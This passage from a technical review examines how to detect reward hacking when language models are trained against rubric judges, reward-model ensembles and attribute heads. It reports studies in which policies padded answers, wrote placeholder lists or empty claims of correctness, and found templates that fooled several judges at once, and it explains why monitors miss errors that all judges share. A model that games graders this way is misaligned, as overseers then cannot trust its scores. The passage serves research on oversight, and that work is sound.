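| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much the curves would vary between runs.

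HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, supports the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in exploitation, which makes it an imperfect alarm. Suppose that between two checkpoints the policy earns 100 new credits by improving its answers and 40 through the judge's mistakes, for a rate of 29%. If real improvement later slows to 20 new credits while the mistakes still yield 40, the rate jumps to 67%. Plotting the number of rejected credits next to the rate guards against this false alarm. In these experiments the count also made it possible to identify the weak judge, which produced about seven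 times as many rejected credits as the strong one.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort more than 53,000 rejected credits by the training judge's mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These shares barely changed during training or between the two judges, so a change in the kind of mistake would not have served as a warning. The result also suggests that the weak and strong judges make similar kinds of mistakes and differ mainly in how often they make them.

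### The same panel with and without the rubric

The medical run with the strong judge looked safe by the exploitation rate. The training judge's and the panel's scores stayed close until the end. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the final model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

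The judges also rated each answer without the rubric, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. The changes here and in the next table come from unrounded figures.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
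| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria into those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and those that penalize a fault, such as a false statement. The first kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer might be misleading or bloated.

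| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards presence (all) | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Presence: style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| Penalizes faults (all) | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |
| Faults: incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
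| Faults: broken constraints | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

These percentages probably come from the panel judges, not the training judge. The appendix calls them "fractional-judge satisfaction", which appears to mean the share of panel judges who marked a criterion as met. The training judge agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria before training, so its marks may well have been similar. But nobody has published the training judge's marks by type of criterion, so we can only infer what an internal monitor would have shown.

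If the marks were similar, an internal monitor that sorted the criteria by type would have recorded a gap of about 17 points between criteria that reward presence and criteria that penalize faults. Its operator might reasonably have ignored the gap, because one type carried 90% of the reward and should rise faster even in a run without reward hacking. A closer look would have reassured the operator further. The criteria about incorrect statements improved by 2.9 points, although the judges' rating of factual correctness fell. The criteria for style and communication also improved, although the judges' rating of conciseness fell by half.

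An external monitor that used the same rubric would also have given no warning, since the panel and the training judge agreed when they scored with it. Only the judges working without the rubric reported a decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise found that the choice of criteria could reverse the verdict on a medical policy. A stronger judge corrects mistakes in applying a rubric but still misses whatever the rubric leaves out, so at some checkpoints the held-out judge should rate named qualities without seeing the rubric.

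The true size of the trained model's decline is less certain. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the judges' instructions put long answers at a disadvantage. They told judges to give an answer with one or two errors a 5 for factual correctness and an answer with five or more a 1, regardless of how many statements it contained. As training progressed, answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria they met. The trained model may just have made more statements, each about as reliable as before, but that would not explain why the panel marked more of the criteria against incorrect statements as met.

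The same comparison on HealthBench prompts gave a milder result. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.42, conciseness by 1.38 and the overall rating by 0.24. The physicians' rubrics for those prompts, which were never used in training, gave more weight to faults (22.5%). The criteria about incorrect statements and the rating for factual correctness again moved in opposite directions.

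### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that requires no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy answers with how it would answer if it were given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the engineer puts the rubric into the policy's instructions and has it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes the probability of each answer twice, once with the rubric in its instructions and once with only the user's prompt. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), the gap is

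$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i) - \ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i, C_i)\big]$$

where o is an answer, x the prompt, C the rubric, n the number of prompts and K the number of answers to each. Answers written with the rubric in view are normally more probable when the rubric is there, so Δ is normally negative. It rises toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without help. Apart from its sign, Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

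The measure works only if answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. On the panel's scale, the untrained model scored 0.25 on medical prompts without the rubric and 0.75 with it. During training with the weak judge, the score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. A rise in Δ therefore meant that answers written without the rubric were improving, not that answers written with it were getting worse.

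Within each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak judge, Δ leveled off or declined midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. An engineer who stopped the medical runs at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score across all three policy sizes. Stopping at the peak of the training score would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%. Longer answers do not seem to explain the result, because answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where Δ stalled.

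The correlations are limited evidence, because two curves that both climb for most of a run will correlate strongly whatever drives them. The agreement about when to stop is better evidence, though the panel's score was nearly flat around its peak. In the medical run with the 7-billion-parameter policy, it was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350. Engineers can recognize a peak in Δ only after it has fallen for a checkpoint or two, so they can use the signal to decide when to go back to an earlier version, but it gives no advance notice.

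Δ also misses flaws that the rubric misses, because it measures how closely the policy imitates answers written to satisfy the rubric, including any padding the rubric encourages. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving through the final checkpoint, but when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers to that checkpoint's.

### Training an image model on one attribute

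Image generation offers a clearer example of one attribute score diverging from the others. Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) present a training method for image models in *MEND* and test what happens when it runs for too long. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to score highly on a predictor of how attractive people find an image. This predictor never sees the prompt. Other evaluators scored the images but did not affect training. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, while PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 predict which images people will prefer.

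| Updates | Aesthetic score (the reward) | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 0.239 | 20.62 | −0.49 | −6.58 |
| 50 | 8.84 | 0.155 | 19.90 | −0.84 | −5.90 |
| 100 | 9.35 | 0.123 | 18.91 | −1.27 | −6.28 |
| 150 | 9.53 | 0.107 | 18.58 | −1.48 | −6.76 |
| 200 | 9.66 | 0.099 | 18.43 | −1.56 | −6.71 |

The aesthetic score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while CLIPScore fell by more than half. When Saini and colleagues used PickScore as the reward instead, the aesthetic score and all the other evaluators' scores in the table were higher after 200 updates than before training. At least in this pair of runs, divergence between the reward and the outside judges distinguished a reward that didn't depend on the prompt from one that did.

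The paper describes every other evaluator as collapsing, but HPSv3 hardly changed. At update 50, the first checkpoint, it was higher than at the start, while the other three had fallen, so an engineer who relied on HPSv3 alone would have seen an improvement. The score may have had little room to fall, because the sampling setting in this test produced poor images even before training. With a more usual setting, the untrained model scored 2.85 on the same prompts. An evaluator that already gives the reference policy a very low score is a poor choice for detecting reward hacking.

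By update 50, 60% of the eventual loss in CLIPScore and more than 80% of the gain in the aesthetic score had already occurred. A check every 50 updates would therefore have detected the failure only after most of the damage.

### When the held-out judge is biased too

A skeptic may object that the held-out judge is just another model with its own prejudices, so a difference between two judges does not reveal which one is wrong. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed prejudice cannot produce the pattern they look for. Write the held-out judge's average score as

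$$h(t) = q(t) + b$$

where q is true quality at checkpoint t and b is a constant bias. If h falls while the training judge's score rises, q must have fallen, apart from random noise, because b cancels out of any change between checkpoints.

Marks of "met" and "not met" require a slightly different calculation. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a fixed share f of the criteria that an answer fails, and wrongly fails a fixed share m of the criteria that it meets. If the true pass rate is p, the judge reports on average

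$$\hat p = f + (1 - f - m)\,p$$

As long as f and m add up to less than one, the reported pass rate rises whenever the true rate rises, so fixed error rates cannot turn an improvement into a decline. But they can widen the gap between two judges' scores. If the true pass rate rises from 30% to 50% and the training judge makes each kind of error 5% of the time, its reported rate rises from 32% to 50%. A stricter held-out judge with the same f that wrongly fails 40% of met criteria reports a rise from 21.5% to 32.5%. The gap grows from 10.5 to 17.5 points without any hacking, so a falling held-out score is stronger evidence of hacking than a widening gap.

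Yang and colleagues saw the held-out score fall clearly, by 22 points in science, but in the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, the panel's score fell only from 0.379 to 0.360 after its peak. The decline on HealthBench makes that small drop more credible.

The reply also assumes that the bias stays constant while the policy changes, and reinforcement learning changes a policy's style. If the held-out judge dislikes long answers or bulleted lists, its bias depends on the style s of the answers:

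$$h(t) = q(t) + b\big(s(t)\big)$$

A policy that moves toward that style can then lose points without any decline in quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their two curves cannot rule this out, so they examined the answers and found that the late ones were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders. In science, every late answer reached the length limit. Such answers are hard to call good, but this inspection does not show how much of the fall in score came from lost content and how much from the judge penalizing the format.

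Comparison with human experts only partly establishes the panel's reliability. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 expert marks in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for the weak training judge. But the strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, almost matching the panel. Its close agreement with the panel during training may therefore partly reflect shared errors. The experts also marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, older models that had not trained against these judges, so the marks do not show how the panel's accuracy changes when a policy adopts the style that its training judge rewards.

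An engineer can test for a style-dependent bias by rewriting a sample of the reference policy's answers in the style of a late checkpoint, matching its length, headings and lists without changing the substance. If the held-out judge scores the rewritten answers much lower than the originals, part of the divergence comes from style. Human experts could also review a few dozen late answers on which the two judges disagree, which would be a more relevant check than agreement on ordinary text.

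Bias can also hide a hack if the held-out judge rewards the same tricks as the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained policy learned to write answers that deceived both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, a commercial model not used in training. The three judges were far from independent, since the training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and OpenAI developed both the gold judge and GPT-4.1. The test with rewritten answers would help here too. If a held-out judge raises its score when only the style has changed, its scores will tend to move with the training judge's, so agreement between the two is not reassuring.

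## How the signal differs from disagreement in a reward-model ensemble

Developers use ensembles of reward models because an exploit that works on one model may not work on the others, so a wide spread of scores suggests that some of the scores are wrong. An engineer could plot both this spread and the divergence among attribute scores over a training run, but the two curves mean different things because ensemble members all estimate the same quality and attribute heads estimate different ones.

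If an answer has true quality q and ensemble member j has error e_j, then members j and k score the answer q + e_j and q + e_k. The difference between these scores is only error, so if the members give a 2 and a 5, at least one of them is wrong. The difference between two attribute scores also includes the real difference between the attributes, so a correctness head and a verbosity head that give a 2 and a 5 may both be right.

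Disagreement among ensemble members reflects error only after their scores are calibrated. As with attribute heads, a model trained on comparisons can have any constant added to all its scores for a prompt without changing the training loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that without such a correction, the standard deviation among members can be spuriously large.

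Similar architectures can produce either kind of signal. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles with several small heads on one shared network, a layout much like ArmoRM's, but every head learns to predict the same reward. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematical model, by contrast, each attribute head has its own hidden true score. They assume that the noise in each attribute's labels correlates with the noise in the overall preference labels.

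### Cost, independence and diagnosis

Attribute scores add almost no computation or memory to the training run, but an ensemble of five separate reward models takes five times the training and memory of one, and each model has to score every answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts the storage for ten separate models at roughly 90 GB, and saves space by placing ten heads on one shared network. An ensemble used only for monitoring can also run at checkpoints instead of at every step.

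Sharing a network makes the members of an ensemble less independent. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison between ensembles of linear heads and ensembles in which each member has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the network. The ensembles with adapters resisted reward hacking better. Attribute heads usually share nearly the whole network, so they are closer to the ensembles of linear heads.

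The two alarms also help with different parts of the diagnosis. An ensemble alarm indicates that some scores are wrong but not which quality to examine. Li and colleagues object that ensembles do not trace a behavior to a particular component of the reward. An attribute alarm can show that correctness has fallen behind helpfulness, but the engineer must still find out whether the policy made a real trade-off or exploited one of the heads.

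### Disagreement as a penalty

Researchers have mostly used ensemble disagreement to change the reward, not to trigger an alarm. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k of k reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

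The mean still rises if a single model greatly overrates an answer. The worst-case reward is the lowest score in the ensemble, so a bad answer gets a high reward only if every model overrates it. The third version subtracts the variance among the scores, multiplied by a constant λ, so an answer loses reward when the models score it differently.

Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxy models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They optimized a policy of 1.4 billion parameters by PPO for 3,000 steps and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest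 reward.

With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-parameter models, optimizing the worst-case or penalized reward produced no reward hacking, but optimizing the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three gave final gold scores higher than a single reward model's, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Under PPO, the worst-case and penalized rewards reduced reward hacking but stopped it only with a small drift penalty of 0.01. Stopping it with a single reward model took a drift penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

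Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five scores, the part of their work closest to an alarm. When PPO optimized the mean, the variance almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and rose about 2.5-fold. Disagreement therefore grew in the kind of run most open to reward hacking, but they did not set an alarm threshold or measure lead time.

With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. The penalty is meant to limit this rise, but it also makes the variance less useful as a warning. The policy learns to avoid answers that the reward models disagree about, so the exploits that remain are more likely to be ones that every model scores too highly. Runs with the variance penalty but no drift penalty still showed some reward hacking, so a nearly flat variance does not rule it out.

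### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded

The five members of each of these ensembles started from the same pretrained language model, which may have given them similar weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and writing summaries that stay faithful to a source document.

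The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones had a mean accuracy of 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the drift penalty was weak. It was also lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

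Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave better results. The largest reward models chose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and an evaluator compared each choice with the starting policy's summary. The evaluator preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time for single models on average, 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% for ensembles that differed in pretraining seed.

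Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found five hacks that the ensembles did not prevent. To find them, they trained policies against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds and against its individual members, and compared the results:

- In conversations, the share of replies written as lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data, only about 8% of replies were lists, whether raters had preferred them or not.
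- Reddit summaries grew longer under every member, and doubled in length under the ensemble.
- The summaries also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post, allowing for gaps, doubled under the ensemble.
- Policies trained for faithfulness wrote much shorter summaries.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a summary without figures cannot get one wrong.

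Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that every ensemble member rewarded these changes, although the evidence about lists is clear for only three members. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward those distant answers, and every member may make the same mistake on them.

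Attribute scores might have revealed some of these hacks. A verbosity head's score should rise when summaries double in length, even if every member of an ensemble scores those summaries too highly. But a longer summary can also be a better one, so someone would still have had to find out why verbosity rose.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Both sets of experiments used models that are now small and old. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used newer models, with evaluators from four model families. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved grade-school mathematics problems. The evaluators were the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

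When the policy was its own only evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty assertions that its answer was correct. Using the four evaluators together made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The policy found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. Rentschler and Roberts did not report the spread among the four scores, which might still have triggered an alarm if one evaluator rejected the templates.

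Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tracked disagreement as the spread among reward models. They trained Qwen3-14B against three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, from three starting points that earlier training had kept close to the original model to different degrees. Across the three runs, the average spread was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and their measure of cumulative damage from reward hacking was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8. Runs with more disagreement had more damage, but the damage more than tripled between the last two runs while the spread rose by only 3%.

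This is weak evidence that the spread would work as an alarm. Sahoo and colleagues had only three runs, and they describe the correlation between spread and damage over time only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Their measure of the gap between proxy and true reward also reached minus 3 million in one run, probably because the formula divides by a starting score at or near zero.

### Why averaging keeps shared error

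Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement can stay low while an ensemble is badly wrong. After putting the scores of J judges on a common scale, they write judge j's score for answer a to prompt x as

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a)$$

The offset b_j is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect which answer has the highest average score. The error e_j varies from answer to answer, and a policy can exploit it.

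Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble overrate an answer by 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 points. The ensemble's mean score is then 3 points too high, but the variance of the scores reflects only how far each error is from that average: 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. If all five models had overrated the answer by exactly 3 points, the mean would have been just as wrong and the disagreement would have been zero.

In geometric terms, the five errors form a vector. Averaging keeps the part of the vector that points in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), while disagreement measures the part at right angles to it. When every judge has error variance s² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error and the expected disagreement D are

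$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = s^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The second formula assumes that all judges have the same offset on a prompt. If their offsets differ, disagreement is higher even without any error that a policy could exploit. The effective number of judges is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is how many independent judges would give an equally reliable average. For five judges:

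| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 s² | 0.80 s² | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 s² | 0.48 s² | 1.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 s² | 0.16 s² | 1.19 |

The two variances always add up to s². So among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members disagree most has the most reliable average, and an engineer who took low disagreement as a sign of quality would choose the least reliable one.

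The individual error variances can also change during training. If each model's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u_j, the mean error has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and the expected disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. Answers that only some models overrate increase Var(u), which would explain the rise in disagreement that Coste and colleagues observed. Disagreement doesn't change when every model overrates an answer by the same amount, because only c changes.

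Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can exploit the mean error. If a generator draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, apart from the average offset, where v is the variance of the mean error. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For the best of 32 answers, it is 1.18 s with independent judges and 2.41 s when ρ is 0.8. The bound does not cover unrestricted reinforcement learning, in which the policy can move to answers where the calibration fails.

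Adding reward models to an ensemble does not remove the error they share. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a policy optimized against an ensemble approaches the best achievable gold score at a rate of 1/√n as the number of members n grows, provided the members' errors average out. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased reward.

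### How much error current judges share

Recent measurements suggest that language-model judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one. A monitor that measures disagreement would have ranked those items among the safest.

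Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several groups of judges that had to choose the better of two answers. These are their results on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench:

| Group | Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
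| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| All of these together | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors, even when they came from different companies. Across the six frontier models, the error correlation averaged 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family. It was 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one, so mixing strong and weak judges added more independent information than mixing companies did. More independence didn't guarantee a better verdict, since a majority vote of all eleven judges was 91.5% accurate, while a vote of the three frontier judges from different companies was 93.3% accurate.

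When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a judge, trained the same way from a different random seed, the effective number rose by only 0.11. Both studies tested judges on fixed sets of examples. Training a policy against a panel favors answers that every judge overrates, so the judges' shared error may be larger on the policy's answers than on those examples.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

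It might seem that a cleverer statistic could separate true quality from shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can do this from the judges' scores alone. Take any function h(x, a) that averages zero over the answers to a prompt, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q' = q + h \qquad\qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

The sum q′ + b_j + e_j′ equals q + b_j + e_j, so every score stays the same. The new errors still average zero, as the model requires. Different true qualities can therefore produce identical scores, and no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them.

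For example, suppose all five judges raise their scores by 2 points when the policy starts its answers with a bulleted summary. The summary may really make the answers 2 points better, or it may add nothing and every judge overrates it by 2 points. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, so the engineer needs either outside evidence or an extra assumption about the errors to tell them apart.

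*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a similar limit for reinforcement learning in which a verifier (a program or model) marks each answer as correct or incorrect. A monitor cannot tell which accepted answers are hacks if its only information about correctness is the verifier's marks. This holds even if the monitor sees the whole training record, including the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

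### Audits on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their account on five reward models from three families, with two small language models generating the answers. A panel of four reward models had an effective size of only about 1.5. Choosing the best of 32 answers by the panel's average instead of by one model reduced the overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not picking the best available answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. A reward model from another family estimated true quality, so these figures include its errors.

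A second audit tested all 31 combinations of the five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers. The full panel picked a correct answer more often than single models did, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Taking the minimum score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement was not reliably better than taking the plain average. Both methods picked a correct answer on 10.8% of prompts, compared with 10.0% for the average.

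That result does not contradict the gains Coste and colleagues reported, because their search covered far more answers, up to 12,500. The generator in the audit also solved only 3% of the problems, so the methods could not differ much.

Disagreement might still help developers choose which examples to train on. Afrin and Shihab tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They trained one version of the policy on the prompts where the judges disagreed most and another on random prompts, using the ensemble's average score to label the better answer in each pair.

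In three paired runs, a held-out judge scored the version trained on high-disagreement prompts higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment neither shows nor rules out a benefit. The method also misses examples that every judge overrates, because it selects those on which the judges' errors differ.

### One noisy anchor and two independent ones

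Outside evidence has problems of its own. Suppose an engineer estimates true quality with a held-out judge, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The anchor reports q + η, where η is its own random error. Subtracting the anchor's score from that of judge j gives, apart from the offset,

$$r_j - (q + \eta) = e_j - \eta$$

The same −η appears in every judge's estimated error. If the anchor underrates an answer by 2 points, all five judges appear to overrate it by 2 points, as if they shared an error. An anchor whose noise has variance τ² therefore adds τ² to the apparent variance of the mean error and leaves the disagreement unchanged. Random noise mostly cancels in averages over many prompts, but a systematic bias in the anchor does not.

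Two anchors with independent errors η₁ and η₂ solve this particular problem. The engineer computes the mean error relative to each anchor and multiplies the two results:

$$(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2) = \bar e^2 - \bar e\,\eta_1 - \bar e\,\eta_2 + \eta_1\eta_2$$

If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms average zero over many answers, leaving only the variance of the mean error. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single anchor with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors gave 0.623.

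Finding independent anchors is much harder than doing the calculation. Two reward models from different families ranked answers with a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Two frontier judges would also be a bad choice, because Hossain and colleagues found that such models share many errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge.

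They also used the two-anchor method to derive a guarantee on how far a search could exploit the ensemble, and tested it on math problems with 80 pairs of answers. The guarantee was too loose to be useful in all 855 cases, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

A few known answers may be more useful during training than for such a guarantee. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of training prompts, and it declined only slightly when they did so on 1%.

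### Which results apply to attribute heads

The limit on what an engineer can learn from scores is stricter for attribute heads. Members of an ensemble all estimate one q, so h must be the same for every member, and an engineer can recover the differences between their errors from calibrated scores. Each attribute head has its own true value q_k, so adding a different h_k to each q_k and subtracting it from e_k changes the differences between the heads' errors without changing any score. An engineer therefore cannot recover those differences from attribute scores.

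The analysis of averaging also applies. If the reward is a weighted sum of head scores with fixed weights w_k, its error is the weighted sum of the heads' errors, and weighting does not remove an error that all heads share. The search bound holds with the variance of this weighted error in place of v. The two-anchor method also works if both anchors estimate the same weighted combination of qualities, or if each attribute has its own pair, since an overall rating of an answer is not an anchor for its verbosity.

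The disagreement formula and its use as a penalty both require all the scores to estimate the same quantity. Suppose a short, correct answer has standardized scores of 1.0 for helpfulness, 1.5 for correctness and −1.0 for verbosity, and a mediocre answer has 0.5 on all three. Both average 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers the first answer's reward to −0.08 and leaves the second at 0.5. Under the worst-case rule, the first answer's reward would be −1.0, its verbosity score, although the user may have wanted a brief answer.

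An engineer also cannot calculate an effective number of heads from the correlations among their scores, because the formula requires correlations among errors, and scores also correlate when the qualities themselves do. For example, human ratings of helpfulness and correctness are closely correlated in HelpSteer2, but that is little evidence of whether the two heads make the same mistakes.

With enough compute, an engineer could combine the two signals by training a small ensemble for each important attribute. Given three calibrated correctness models and three helpfulness models, a spread among the correctness scores would indicate error in measuring correctness, and the gap between the two group averages would show how far the attributes had diverged. If the gap widened while the models in each group still agreed, the cause could be either a real trade-off or a trick that fools all three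 models of the same attribute.

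## When every attribute score rises together

If a hack raises every attribute score about equally, the scores don't diverge, so an alarm based on divergence among them isn't triggered. This can happen because the heads use the same features of an answer, because one surface trait satisfies many criteria, or because the scores are so close to their maximum that they have no room to separate.

### Heads that read the same features

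In a design such as ArmoRM, head k computes its score as a weighted sum of the features, r_k = w_kᵀf. If training shifts the policy's average feature vector by Δf, the gap between the standardized averages of two heads becomes

$$\bar z_k - \bar z_l = \Big(\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k} - \frac{w_l}{\sigma_l}\Big)^{\top} \Delta f$$

The gap stays at zero whenever Δf is perpendicular to the vector in brackets, however much both scores rise. ArmoRM's feature vector has 4,096 dimensions, but the gaps among its 19 heads depend on at most 18 independent directions of change. A hack has to change the features in a way that raises the reward, but it can do so without widening the gaps.

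ArmoRM (Wang et al.) takes its frozen network from an existing reward model that gave a single overall score. Its attribute heads therefore use features already trained to predict overall preference, which probably makes the heads more likely to agree.

Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the insides of reward models, to measure the overlap between the directions representing four qualities. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. For ArmoRM, the cosines ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, so all four directions overlapped and at least two nearly coincided. For Skywork-Reward, which has only one head, they ranged from 0.534 to 0.917.

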